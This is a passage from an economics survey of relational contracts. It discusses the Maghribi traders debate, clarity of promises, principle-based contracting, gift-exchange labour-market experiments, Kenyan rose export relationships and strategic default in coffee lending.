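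The boycott therefore depends on merchants expecting each other to take part. If they all expected others to hire the cheat anyway, he would have as much to lose as any other agent, and they would have no reason to avoid him. The boycott also depends on news of the cheating reaching other merchants. If only one merchant knows that his agent has cheated, he can expect the others to go on treating the agent as honest. The agent still has a lot to lose, so the merchant may prefer to keep him if a replacement would be hard to find, and an agent who foresees this will cheat.

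Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this account, arguing that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. In their view, some traders had a web of trusted associates, but it was neither exclusive nor clearly defined, and the traders combined reputation with law much as European merchants did. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that he never denied that the traders used courts and never claimed that their coalition was exclusive. He maintains that reputation in the wider group mattered more for them than for the merchants of Genoa, who relied more on the law.

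Both sides rely on papers from the Geniza, a storeroom in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. The congregation kept old papers there because they might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about known traders, mostly letters but also 55 accounts and 26 court documents. The two sides disagree largely about how to read a few of these documents.

One case concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. According to Greif, Edwards and Ogilvie say that the accusation was made in a court of law and that any damage to Abūn's reputation merely supplemented the legal sanctions. Greif answers that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people met. Abūn complained that a former business associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into partnership with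 him. This seems to be good evidence that uninvolved traders punished him. The case also suggests that they could go too far, since the historian Jessica Goldberg concludes that Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping or widening his circle of associates.

Another trader, Samḥūn ben Da'ud, complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone. Edwards and Ogilvie used a translation that says "here to everyone", which would mean only the people of his own town. Greif points out that the translator added the word "here". Even on the narrower reading, the news had travelled from Egypt to Tunisia.

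The third case shows reputation and law working together. Around 1040 a merchant in Fustat, Ya'qūb, accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. After appealing to a court several times without success, Ya'qūb threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. Yaḥyā wrote that people had turned against him and were withholding money they owed. Edwards and Ogilvie connect this with a separate debt of his father's and see the case as evidence that courts could enforce agreements. Greif says it was all one dispute and Yaḥyā wanted the court to clear his name. If so, the court mattered mainly because its view could affect what other traders thought. Greif accepts that courts made cheating public and helped to define it.

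These letters show fairly convincingly that traders reacted to news of how an agent had treated someone else. They cannot show how much traders relied on reputation compared with courts. By Greif's count, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite mention only four disputes with agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the surviving papers are too biased a sample to measure the importance of the law. This objection seems right, since the papers survived in a synagogue, where the records of a Muslim court would probably not have ended up. The same bias also makes it impossible to estimate how many agents cheated without suffering a boycott.

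### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

A group can punish a breach only if its members agree on what a breach is. The Maghribi trader Khallūf ben Mūsā sold an associate's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the extra profit with the associate, although no law required it and he planned to do less business with the man. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation among the other traders, while Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted a smooth end to the partnership. Under either explanation, he seems to have feared that others might expect more of him than the law did.

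Among the Wisconsin businesses Macaulay studied, custom was more lenient than the law on cancelled orders. A buyer who cancelled was legally liable for the seller's expenses and lost profit. But the buyers he interviewed expected to pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel, and sellers usually accepted this. One lawyer found that clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach of contract, because they didn't think they had done anything wrong. A seller who also saw nothing wrong with cancelling had no reason to punish a buyer for it.

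Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson, in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (2012), distinguish credible promises from clear ones. A promise is clear if both sides understand what it requires. In principle, a company can make its promises credible at once, but a shared understanding may take years to develop. Gibbons and Henderson use this delay to explain why companies struggle to copy their rivals' methods even when they know how the methods work and would gain from them.

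Lincoln Electric, the welding equipment maker, is one of their examples. A rival could easily promise the same year-end bonus, and would have plenty to lose by not paying it. But Lincoln's supervisors judged workers partly on cooperation, and the rival's workers would not know what counted as cooperation. They might wonder whether to help a colleague if it reduced their own piece-rate pay. Lincoln's own promise was not clear in every situation either. In 1992, foreign losses wiped out the profits that normally paid for the bonus, although the American workers had done their jobs well. Donald Hastings, then the new chief executive, later recounted that the company borrowed to pay their bonuses.

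Toyota lets assembly workers pull a cord to stop the line when they see a problem. A competitor can install the same cord in a day, but its workers also have to learn which problems justify stopping the line and trust that managers won't blame them for an unnecessary stop.

Unclear promises can fail even when nobody intends to cheat. In the opening example with δ = 0.95, the promise would fail if more than about one job in five ended in a misunderstanding that broke up the relationship.

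The diamond club's secrecy made its rules less clear. Bernstein describes a dealer who sold a stone without revealing that it had undergone a new treatment to hide its flaws. The arbitrators cancelled the sale but fined him very little, because dealers could not yet have been expected to ask about the treatment. They intended to fine later offenders very heavily. One arbitrator wanted to publish an explanation, but the club did not issue written opinions, so dealers who heard about the small fine through gossip could easily have concluded that the offence was minor. Many foreign diamond exchanges have since compromised by publishing the principle behind a new kind of decision but not the names of the parties.

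### Writing principles into a contract

Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, doubt that future trade alone is enough to hold an incomplete contract together. A major shock can make cheating worth more than the relationship. Even parties who want to continue may disagree about how to respond to it fairly, and it is not obvious how to set up a relational contract. Frydlinger, a lawyer, and Hart, an economist, propose that the parties write moral principles into the formal contract and use them to deal with whatever it does not cover. The method they describe uses six principles: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity.

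The main example is a group of hospital doctors on Vancouver Island, in Canada. Their contract with the local health authority allowed for more paid hours if patient numbers changed, but did not specify when. The group's workload grew as family doctors did less hospital work, and in 2009 and 2010 the authority did not agree to the group's repeated requests for more hours. Some of the doctors eventually refused to take responsibility for admitting emergency patients, and in 2015 the authority temporarily suspended some doctors' hospital privileges.

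In Frydlinger and Hart's model, such quarrels arise because each side has a self-serving idea of what it is owed. Suppose extra help would cost the authority 10 and be worth 15 to the doctors. If each side cares only about itself, the authority thinks it owes no help and the doctors feel entitled to all of it. The authority provides none, so a net gain of 5 is lost. The doctors feel denied the full 15 and retaliate by cooperating less. This costs the authority 0.4 for every 1 they feel denied, or 6, which brings the overall loss to 11.

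Now suppose the principles lead the authority to think it should provide 40 percent of the help, while the doctors expect 60 percent. The authority provides 40 percent, and the waste falls to 3. The doctors feel deprived of help worth 3, so their retaliation adds a loss of only 1.2, for a total of 4.2. In standard theory, the doctors would have paid the authority to provide all the help, since it is worth more to them than it costs to provide. Frydlinger and Hart think people are reluctant to pay for something to which they feel entitled.

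The doctors and the authority began working on a new contract in 2016 and signed it in 2018. Both report that they get on much better, and they go over the principles before every meeting. When the COVID-19 pandemic arrived, the number of patients fell by 60 percent, though those who remained were sicker. The contract had no clause about pandemics, but the two sides agreed on a schedule that cut the doctors' hours and pay and kept all of them employed.

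Frydlinger and Hart argue that models of repeated dealings cannot easily explain this history, because the two sides also had a long future together before 2016, yet stayed in a bad relationship for years instead of renegotiating. Their explanation is that the doctors were genuinely angry, which most such models leave out.

Lack of clarity could also explain much of it. Before signing, the two sides discussed at length what they expected of each other, and this might have helped even without written principles. Frydlinger and Hart acknowledge that these discussions can be seen partly as an attempt to get clarity. They also say they cannot separate the effect of the principles from the rest of the method, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. All of their cases are successes, and Frydlinger helped develop the method and has advised companies on using it, though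 not in these cases. A fair test would also include companies that adopted the principles and still fell out.

Frydlinger and Hart prefer to put principles in a formal contract, although principles might work just as well in an informal agreement. They prefer this partly because the managers who negotiated a deal may leave, and their successors might not feel bound by an informal understanding. Frydlinger and Hart also expect people to take a principle more seriously if breaking it could lead to an expensive court case. However, an opportunistic company could threaten to sue over a vaguely worded principle to win a concession.

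## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory, economists can change one thing at a time, which they couldn't do on Vancouver Island. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) set up a small labour market with real money and compared how people behaved when they could deal with each other again and when they could not. Economists call this kind of market a gift exchange because a firm can give a worker more pay than it has to, and the worker can choose to give something back.

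### How the market works

Seventeen people take part, seven as firms and ten as workers. The market runs for 15 periods, each with the same steps:

1. Firms offer a wage of up to 100 points and state the effort they want. Any worker can accept a public offer. A private offer goes to one worker, whom the firm picks by ID number.
2. Each firm can hire one worker and each worker can take one job, so at least three workers are left without work. They get 5 points each.
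3. Each hired worker chooses an effort level from 1 to 10. The firm must pay the wage whatever the worker chooses.
4. The firm and its worker learn what the worker did and what each of them earned. Nobody else finds out.

Each unit of effort earns the firm 10 points. Effort costs the worker nothing at level 1 and 18 points at level 10, with each step up costing 1 to 3 points. Their combined earnings are highest at level 10, at 82 points, but a worker who cares only about this period's earnings will choose level 1. The instructions used the terms buyer, seller and quality so that participants would not apply their ideas about how employees ought to behave.

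Everyone knew that the market would close after period 15. If all the players were selfish and knew it, cooperation would unravel backward from the last period, and effort would stay at 1 throughout.

The economists ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, the computer enforced the effort the firm had asked for. In the second, nobody enforced it, but people kept the same ID number, so a firm could go back to a worker it liked. In the third, nobody enforced effort and everyone got a new number each period, so a firm could not find its previous worker again. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011) tabulates the results beside those of a later experiment.

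| | Enforced effort | Unenforced, fixed numbers | Unenforced, changing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort | 9.3 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Average wage | 33 | 40 | 24 |
| Firm's earnings per trade | 60 | 29 | 9 |
| Worker's earnings per trade | 17 | 29 | 21 |
| Trades between partners who dealt for one period only | 89% | 38% | 92% |
| Trades in relationships of 2 to 5 periods | 7% | 17% | 8% |
| Trades in relationships of 6 periods or more | 4% | 45% | 0% |

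When contracts were enforced, firms had no reason to care whom they hired, and they kept most of the gain. Without enforcement, firms with fixed ID numbers looked for a good worker and tried to keep them. Brown and colleagues compare the result to "a collection of bilateral trading islands". The successful relationships combined generous pay with high effort from the start.

Firms disciplined workers by deciding whether to rehire them. In the fixed-number version, each extra unit of effort raised a worker's chance of another private offer by about 9 percentage points and the wage in that offer by about 5 points relative to the public wage. Firms offered their previous worker 49 points on average, while public offers averaged 25. A worker who lost a good job therefore had to compete for a worse one, and might find no job and earn only 5 points.

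In *Institutions and Contract Enforcement*, Falk, Huffman and Macleod (2008) repeated the fixed-number version in Bonn with 18 periods and found an average effort of 6.4. Firms dropped nearly every worker who had made little effort and almost none who had chosen level 10. Workers earned 35 points a period in jobs that began with a private offer and 24 in jobs that began with a public one.

### When workers can easily find another job

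In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the threat of dismissal motivates workers because jobs are hard to find. To test whether the threat still works when jobs are easy to find, Brown and colleagues reversed the ratio, so that ten firms competed for seven workers. Average effort in the fixed-number version was 6.7, which was hardly a change. The average wage rose to 54, which left workers with 44 points per trade and firms with 13.

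Workers still stood to lose money if dismissed, because their current firm usually offered more than outsiders did. But its offers now exceeded public ones by only 15 points, compared with 24 when jobs were scarce. Firms rewarded effort with renewal as readily as before, but workers accepted only 72 percent of renewal offers, down from 98 percent. In about three-quarters of the refusals, the worker took another job that paid at least as much. In 16 cases the worker took a job that paid less, and in 14 of these the old firm had cut the wage or failed to raise it.

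Relationships of six periods or more now accounted for 23 percent of trades instead of 45 percent, but relationship length varied so much between sessions that this difference could be due to chance.

Effort seems to have held up because wages were higher and some people work harder for a good wage even if they will never meet the firm again. In the version with changing numbers, where only this kind of response was possible, average effort was 4.9 when workers were scarce and 3.3 when jobs were scarce. The experiment supports the claim that relational contracts can survive without unemployment, but it is weaker evidence that dismissal disciplines workers as well when workers are scarce as when jobs are scarce.

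### When firms cannot dismiss

Falk and colleagues then removed the threat of dismissal. Once a firm had hired the same worker by private offer two periods in a row, it had to keep offering that worker a job until the market closed and could not lower the wage. Only the worker could end the relationship. The first of the two periods therefore served as probation.

When workers were protected from dismissal after probation, average effort in lasting relationships fell from 8.4 to 5.5. Already in the second period of a relationship, 54 percent of workers put in less effort than in the first, compared with 23 percent when firms could still dismiss them. During probation, workers tried slightly harder than they otherwise would have, because they had more to gain from passing it. Once protected, workers left in only 3 of 283 cases.

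In two further versions, firms could also promise a bonus. They decided how much to pay after seeing the worker's effort, and nothing forced them to pay.

| | Share of possible gains achieved | Firms that never formed a lasting relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Wage only, firms can dismiss | 64% | 9% |
| Wage only, no dismissal after probation | 52% | 23% |
| Wage and bonus, no dismissal after probation | about 63% | 19% |
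| Wage and bonus, firms can dismiss | 69% | 17% |

Bonuses brought effort in lasting relationships back up to 8.2. In the version published in 2015, Falk and colleagues conclude that bonuses completely offset the harm from dismissal barriers. But firms had to pay larger bonuses to get the same effort when they could not dismiss anyone.

These results fit MacLeod and Malcomson's model badly. It predicts that when jobs are scarce, high wages backed by dismissal should work much better than bonuses, but in the experiment bonuses did slightly better. When firms could both pay bonuses and dismiss workers, the average relationship lasted only 2.2 periods, down from 5.9 with wages alone. A firm that expects to deal with a worker about twice has little future trade to protect, so many firms probably paid bonuses partly because they felt they owed them. In earlier one-shot experiments that Falk and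 colleagues cite, firms also paid bonuses for good work although they had nothing to gain later.

### Interruptions and low expectations

Relationships outside the laboratory often stop for reasons that are nobody's fault. In *Worker-firm relational contracts in the time of shutdowns* (Linardi and Camerer, 2021), firms faced a 0, 10 or 50 percent chance per period of having to shut down and hire nobody for several periods, so even a worker who had done everything right could lose the job. The market was just as efficient even with very frequent shutdowns, but workers juggled several employers instead of settling with one, and inequality between workers grew. In an earlier version, *Can Relational Contracts Survive Stochastic Interruptions?*, jobs were worth less to workers in the downturns, but this did not reduce efficiency either.

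The shutdowns were public, which probably helped. Workers knew that a firm that had closed was not punishing anyone, and could expect it to rehire good workers. The experiment provides less evidence about interruptions that the other side might mistake for a breach.

Firms also have to believe that generosity will pay before they try it. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, used the same market of seven and ten over 15 periods. Before it opened, they showed the firms real effort choices from past sessions. Some firms saw trustworthy workers and others saw untrustworthy ones. The economists combined this with three sets of rules:

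| Rules | Effect of raising firms' trust |
|---|---|
| Wage promises not binding, changing numbers | None |
| Binding wages, changing numbers | Higher wages and effort at first, then a decline |
| Binding wages, fixed numbers | Large and lasting gains |

Under the first set of rules, firms promised high wages and rarely paid them, so even workers who would have worked hard in return for good pay soon stopped trying. Under the second, trusting firms paid well but could not tell good workers from bad ones, and slowly learned that high wages lost them money on average. Under the third, trusting firms could pay well, see who worked hard and keep those workers. Distrustful firms under the same rules offered low wages from the start, got little effort, and never learned that higher wages might have worked.

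Bartling and colleagues explain this with a model in which the third set of rules has both a good and a bad equilibrium. Relational contract theory usually looks for the best agreement that people could sustain. These firms could have sustained a good one, but the distrustful firms still ended up in the bad equilibrium.

### Fairness or future trade

Perhaps people in these markets work hard because they think it fair, and the prospect of another contract has little to do with it. The version with changing numbers removes that prospect and leaves fairness in place. Average effort was then 3.3, well above the selfish minimum of 1. About 40 percent of workers left the firm at least 30 percent of the gain from the trade, according to the table in *Competition and Relational Contracts*. (The text of the 2011 version gives 60 percent, which appears to be the share who left the firm less than that.)

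Effort rose to 6.9 when ID numbers were fixed, but workers' concern for their next contract cannot explain the whole increase, because firms also paid higher wages. When ID numbers changed, 10 more points of wage went with about 1.1 more units of effort if jobs were scarce and 1.0 if workers were scarce. Applying those rates to the higher wages gives a rough estimate of how much of the increase came from wages and how much from concern for the next contract.

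| Effort above the minimum of 1 | Jobs scarce | Workers scarce |
|---|---|---|
| With changing numbers | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Added by higher wages alone | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Remainder, from the worker's wish to be rehired | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Total with fixed numbers | 5.9 | 5.7 |

Both explanations account for part of the second row. Workers who respond to a good wage do so out of fairness, but firms pay such wages because they can choose whom to rehire. The estimate for the worker's wish to be rehired averages over all 15 periods, including the final ones, so it understates how much the prospect of another contract mattered earlier.

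The last period is a cleaner test because someone who works hard only out of fairness has no reason to stop then if the wage is the same. In the Bonn experiment, 58 percent of workers whose firms rehired them for the last period put in less effort than in the period before, and 36 percent went straight from level 10 to level 1. Firms also cut wages somewhat, but effort still fell by 3 units after Falk and colleagues adjusted for the terms offered. In the Zurich markets, effort also fell sharply near the end when ID numbers were fixed, but not when they changed. We would expect these results if people had been working partly to get their next contract.

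Even in the last period, workers in Bonn made more effort when the wage was higher, which no selfish worker would have done. In the probation experiment, many workers eased off as soon as they were safe, but some continued at close to full effort, which also suggests a mix of selfish and fair-minded workers.

Firms also looked ahead. Brown and colleagues find that the link between a worker's past effort and next wage weakened in period 15, the last period. If firms had raised good workers' wages only out of gratitude, the link would have stayed just as strong. They also cite an experiment by Brian Roe and Steven Wu, who measured how selfish each person was in separate one-shot decisions before running a labour market, and found that reputation disciplined both selfish workers and selfish firms.

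In eight gift-exchange experiments, Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein found that incentives can displace cooperation that people would otherwise have offered freely (*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, 2025). Baker and colleagues' model doesn't include this effect. In their model, formal pay weakens a promise only by making a breach less costly.

### How a few fair workers discipline the rest

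Fairness and the prospect of future dealings also reinforce each other. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that selfish players may imitate fair ones for most of a game with a known end, as long as nobody can be sure who is selfish.

A simplified version of the market has one firm and one worker. Each period the firm can offer a wage of 59 for effort 10, which gives each of them 41, or a wage of 5 for effort 1, which gives each of them 5. A fair worker who gets 59 always provides effort 10, while a selfish worker does so only if it earns him more than shirking. Once a worker shirks on the high wage, the firm knows that he is selfish and never offers him that wage again.

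In period 15, a selfish worker who is paid 59 will shirk, and the firm loses 49. If the worker is fair, the firm earns 41. The low wage would earn the firm 5, so the high wage is worth offering only if the firm thinks the worker is at least 60 percent likely to be fair (0.6 × 41 − 0.4 × 49 = 5).

In period 14, doing the work costs a selfish worker 18. If it persuades the firm to offer 59 again in the last period instead of 5, he gains 54. So he will work if doing so raises his chance of the high wage by more than about 33 percentage points.

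Suppose the firm thinks that the worker is 36 percent likely to be fair. If selfish workers always imitated fair ones in period 14, the firm would learn nothing from good work and would not offer the high wage in period 15. If they never did, good work would prove that a worker was fair, so a selfish worker would gain by imitating. In equilibrium, a selfish worker does good work in period 14 with probability 3/8. The firm then gets good work 0.36 + 0.64 × 3/8 = 60 percent of the time, just enough to make the high wage worth offering in that period. A worker who has done good work is now 0.36/0.60 = 60 percent likely to be fair, which is just enough to make the high wage worth offering again in period 15.

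One extra period lowers the share of fair workers the firm needs from 60 percent to 36 percent. Each further period multiplies that share by 0.6.

| Periods left, including this one | Smallest chance that the worker is fair at which the firm will offer 59 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

If one worker in ten is fair, the firm will offer the high wage from the start, and every selfish worker will do the work through period 10. From period 11, some selfish workers will start to shirk. A larger share of fair workers would delay this. The same logic applies in the real experiment, though the incentive to work is weaker because a shirker could find another firm that did not know what he had done.

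Motives other than fairness can also start this chain. Falk and colleagues cite a paper in which MacLeod observes that the chain needs only some gain from being in the relationship in the last period. People who like to keep promises could provide that gain.

### Small stakes and short horizons

The participants in Zurich were students in fields other than economics and psychology. They earned roughly $20 an hour in sessions that lasted about two hours. The students in Bonn earned about 25 euros for 100 minutes. Linardi and Camerer found the basic pattern again in two different groups of participants.

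Small stakes are a bigger problem for the explanation based on fairness than for the one based on self-interest. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, a selfish worker would face the same choice, because the temptation to shirk and the value of future contracts would grow in the same proportion. A fair worker would have to give up a thousand times as much to stay fair, and some would probably stop. The calculation above suggests that a long relationship could survive this better than a short one, because it needs fewer fair people.

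People barely discount the future over two hours, so these markets do not test how high interest rates can go before a relationship fails. They also leave out much of what makes real promises hard to keep. The firm sees exactly how much effort the worker made, both know what it cost, and in most versions the firm cannot cheat because the wage is binding. Disputes like those in which Fuchs's analyst and boss lose part of their surplus therefore cannot arise. No one can warn other firms about a worker who shirks, so the experiments test the effect of losing one partner's trade, but not the effect of a bad reputation.

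## Trade and supply records

Exporters make promises worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with a few dollars in the Zurich and Bonn markets, and customs offices and lenders keep records of their trade. These records contain prices, quantities and dates, but they rarely show what either side could gain by breaking a promise or what it expects to earn from later trade. In the models, cooperation depends on how those two amounts compare. A relationship may have lasted ten years because both sides feared losing it, because they had learned to trust each other, or because neither could easily find another partner. Economists have therefore looked for markets where something observable, such as an auction price, reveals part of this missing information.

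### Measuring temptation with auction prices

In *The Value of Relationships* (2015), Macchiavello and Morjaria studied Kenyan firms that grow roses and sell them to foreign wholesalers. Roses spoil quickly, so a buyer can refuse to pay and claim that the roses arrived in bad condition, and a court could not tell who was right. Of the 74 growers the researchers interviewed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer. Fewer than a third of those 32 had anything in writing about the volume, quality or timing of deliveries.

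A grower can also send roses to the Dutch auctions, which check the quality and make sure that the seller gets paid. Auction prices vary a lot over the year, while direct buyers usually pay a constant price. This makes it possible to calculate how tempting it is to cheat. Let q be the number of roses promised for a week, w the agreed price and p the auction price. A buyer who refuses to pay keeps wq. A grower who sends the roses to the auction instead gains (p − w)q. Together, these temptations come to

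wq + (p − w)q = pq.

The agreed price cancels out, and the relationship can survive only if its future surplus is worth at least pq.

The average relationship in the study traded about 100,000 roses a week at about 11 euro cents each. The buyer could save 11,000 euros by not paying. If the auction price rose to 20 cents, the grower could gain 9,000 euros by selling at auction instead. If neither cheats at that price, their future trade must be worth at least 20,000 euros to them combined.

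Macchiavello and Morjaria made this calculation for the week of each season when cheating was most tempting. For about 40 percent of relationships, that was the week of Valentine's Day. They used customs records of all Kenyan rose exports over four years, and their main sample has 189 relationships between 56 exporters and 71 buyers. On average, a relationship was worth at least 3.8 weeks of its usual revenue. That minimum is low, at about 7 percent of a year's revenue. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a joint gain of less than 1 percent of revenue every year would be worth that much. Macchiavello and Morjaria also assumed that either side could cheat on only one week's roses before the other stopped trading.

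The true value would equal this minimum if the parties were already trading as much as they could trust each other to. In that case, a higher auction price should force them to trade less. If future trade is worth 20,000 euros and the auction price rises from 20 to 25 cents, the volume they can promise falls from 100,000 roses to 80,000. A 1 percent increase in the auction price should reduce the volume by about 1 percent.

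Macchiavello and Morjaria estimate a reduction of 0.94 percent, very close to the prediction, but the data would also fit any figure from about 0.2 to 1.7 percent. The direction of the effect proves little by itself, because a grower with no interest in the future would also send fewer roses to a fixed-price buyer when auction prices rose. Relationships were no more likely to end in weeks when auction prices were high, which is more telling. Most of the variation in auction prices is seasonal, so the parties can predict when they will be tempted to cheat and agree on volumes that neither will want to cheat on.

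### Why reliability rises and then falls

The relationships also became more valuable with age. When a relationship had 10 percent more past shipments, its estimated value was about 6 percent higher. This compares different seasons of the same relationship, so the increase cannot simply reflect bad relationships ending early. In Levin's model, the best agreement repeats the same terms every period and its value does not depend on its age, so the model does not explain the increase. Buyers may have learned which growers were reliable, or each pair of firms may have become better at working together.

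Ethnic violence in Kenya helped to separate these explanations. It broke out in parts of the country after a disputed election at the end of December 2007, and none of the growers interviewed had expected it. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing, compared with 1 percent elsewhere. They could not fill every order, so they had to choose whom to supply.

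When electoral violence disrupted Kenya's flower industry, growers put their direct buyers first, even though most of those buyers were paying less than the auctions at the time. In the affected regions, sales to the auctions fell by about 50 percent, but sales to direct buyers fell by only about 16 percent. Some growers set up camps for threatened workers or hired extra guards. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, report that firms with direct export relationships lost less production and fewer workers than others. Better-run firms might both attract direct buyers and cope better with a crisis. But when Macchiavello and Morjaria compared the two kinds of sale within each firm, they found that the same firm protected its direct sales more than its auction sales, which differences between firms cannot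 explain.

Growers protected some direct buyers more than others. Deliveries held up best in relationships of intermediate age, and less well in the newest and oldest ones. A model in which the buyer gradually learns whether a grower is reliable can explain both the initial improvement with age and the later decline.

Suppose that half of all new growers are reliable and always deliver in normal times, while the rest miss one delivery in five. After n deliveries without a failure, the chance that a grower is reliable is

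0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ).

In normal times, a single missed delivery proves that a grower is unreliable. During the violence it is weaker evidence, because even a reliable grower may miss one. Suppose a buyer expects a reliable grower to miss a delivery 10 percent of the time during the violence and an unreliable one 28 percent of the time, and will replace any grower who seems less likely to be reliable than a newcomer.

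| Deliveries before the violence | Chance that the grower is reliable | The same chance after a failure in the crisis | Buyer's response to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% | Leaves |
| 4 | 71% | 47% | Leaves |
| 10 | 90% | 77% | Stays |
| 20 | 99% | 97% | Stays |

A new grower who fails to deliver will lose the buyer, but the relationship is not yet worth much. A grower with four deliveries has more to lose and will make a greater effort. After ten deliveries, the buyer will forgive a failure, and after twenty, a failure will hardly change the buyer's opinion, so the grower has little reason to pay for guards and camps.

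In the Kenyan records, reliability was highest in relationships with about 500 past shipments. Regions without violence showed no such pattern. The lower reliability of the oldest relationships counts against the idea that older pairs of firms were simply better at working together. It also counts against a model in which firms fear losing future trade but learn nothing.

The evidence for the fall in reliability is thin, however. Only about two dozen of the 94 relationships in the affected regions were past the peak. Informal insurance might also explain the fall, since old partners might excuse each other in a crisis. Macchiavello and Morjaria reject insurance as the main explanation because deliveries at first rose with the value of the relationship and buyers did not raise their prices to help growers. These arguments are stronger for younger relationships than for the oldest ones.

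By the next season, 17 percent of the relationships in the affected regions had ended, about twice the share elsewhere. Growers who had delivered reliably during the violence were more likely to keep their buyers. According to the American Economic Association, total Kenyan flower sales had returned to their previous volume by that season.

### Coffee mills that default when prices jump

Rose growers know months ahead that prices will peak in February. Coffee prices can jump without warning. Blouin and Macchiavello (2019), in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, used these jumps to identify mills that broke contracts they could have kept. They had the files of a lender that made 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. The loans averaged $473,000 and worked as follows:

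1. Before the harvest, a mill signs a contract to deliver coffee to a foreign buyer at a later date.
2. The lender advances the mill between 40 and 70 percent of the contract's value.
3. The mill buys coffee cherries from farmers and processes them.
4. The mill ships the coffee, and the buyer repays the lender.

These contracts are written, but people in the trade told Blouin and Macchiavello that they are almost impossible to enforce. The price is fixed at signing in 45 percent of them and follows the world price in the rest. A mill that has agreed to sell its coffee for a fixed $400,000 can gain $100,000 by selling it to someone else if the world price is 25 percent higher at delivery. A mill whose price follows the market gains almost nothing by switching buyers.

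Blouin and Macchiavello identified unexpected price rises by comparing the price of coffee at delivery with the futures price when the parties signed, which is what traders were then willing to pay for coffee on the delivery date. When the price was 10 percent higher than expected, defaults rose by about 3 percentage points on fixed-price contracts but did not change noticeably on contracts that followed the market price.

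A mill with a fixed-price contract might also default because it has run out of money, since farmers charge more when the world price rises but the mill's revenue stays the same. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at price jumps after the harvest, when mills had already paid their farmers. A higher price at that point can only help the mill. They compared 123 fixed-price contracts due in the two weeks before or after a jump of at least 3 percent in one week. The default rate was 5.5 percent for contracts due before the jump and 14 percentage points higher for those due after it. This design does more to rule out lack of money as the cause than anything in the Kenyan study, although the sample is small.

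They estimate that between 42 and 59 percent of the defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning the mill could have delivered but chose not to. The upper figure comes from comparing default rates at different prices. Mills defaulted on 14.5 percent of fixed-price contracts when the price was higher than expected and on 6.8 percent otherwise. The difference of 7.7 points is 59 percent of the overall default rate of 13 percent.

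The lender's files do not record whether the coffee reached the buyer, so a default in these figures means only a loan that was at least 90 days late or never repaid. In another 12 percent of cases, the mill or a different buyer repaid the loan on time, which suggests the mill had sold the coffee elsewhere. The pattern is the same if these cases are also counted as defaults. Macchiavello and Miquel-Florensa later applied the test to mills in Costa Rica and found similar results.

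### What happened to the defaulters

Mills that defaulted were less likely to get another loan from the lender, especially if they had defaulted after the price jumped. But almost all of them were still in business years later, so they could evidently survive losing this lender and perhaps a buyer. Blouin and Macchiavello cannot tell whether the lender was punishing these mills or had simply concluded that they were unreliable borrowers. Either way, a mill that can foresee the lender's reaction expects the same loss from defaulting.

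Buyers were often more forgiving. Several said that mills had asked for a higher price after the market rose, which they saw as a sign of an unreliable supplier. One buyer said it usually agreed anyway, because enforcing the contract was almost impossible and refusing the coffee was not always wise. This is closer to the renegotiation in Watson and colleagues' model than to a permanent break.

Buyers did not default when prices fell. They usually hedge against price changes in the futures market, and a buyer who then refuses a shipment may be unable to meet its futures obligations, which courts will enforce. A formal contract with an outsider can therefore make an informal promise easier to keep.

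Price terms also depend on how much the parties trust each other. A fixed price protects the mill if the market falls but tempts it to default if the market rises. A price that follows the market removes both the protection and the temptation. In Blouin and Macchiavello's model, mills with valuable relationships sign fixed-price contracts, and those with less valuable ones have to accept the market price. So strategic defaults occur among the more trusted mills, because the other mills' contracts don't tempt them to default.

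Blouin and Macchiavello use the model to estimate that the median mill would lose 44 percent of the contract's value by defaulting. A mill with that much at stake would keep a fixed-price contract until the world price was roughly 44 percent above the agreed price. In the records, defaults rose most sharply when prices were 50 to 80 percent above what traders had expected. The estimates come from the same contracts, so this comparison is not an independent check.

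Blouin and Macchiavello also estimate that mills would produce about 16 percent more on average if courts could enforce every contract. About a quarter of the mills were unaffected, but 39 percent had to do without protection against price changes and 35 percent could not borrow as much as they could profitably use. Blouin and Macchiavello cite Startz, who studied consumer goods imported into Nigeria and estimated that removing problems with contracts and with finding suppliers would raise welfare in that market by nearly 30 percent. They also cite a field experiment by Bubb, Kaur and Mullainathan in rural India, where weak enforcement of water sales between neighbouring farmers caused large losses of output. Informal sanctions sustain a good deal of trade in these markets, but apparently much less than reliable courts would.

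### Credit for customers who cannot easily leave

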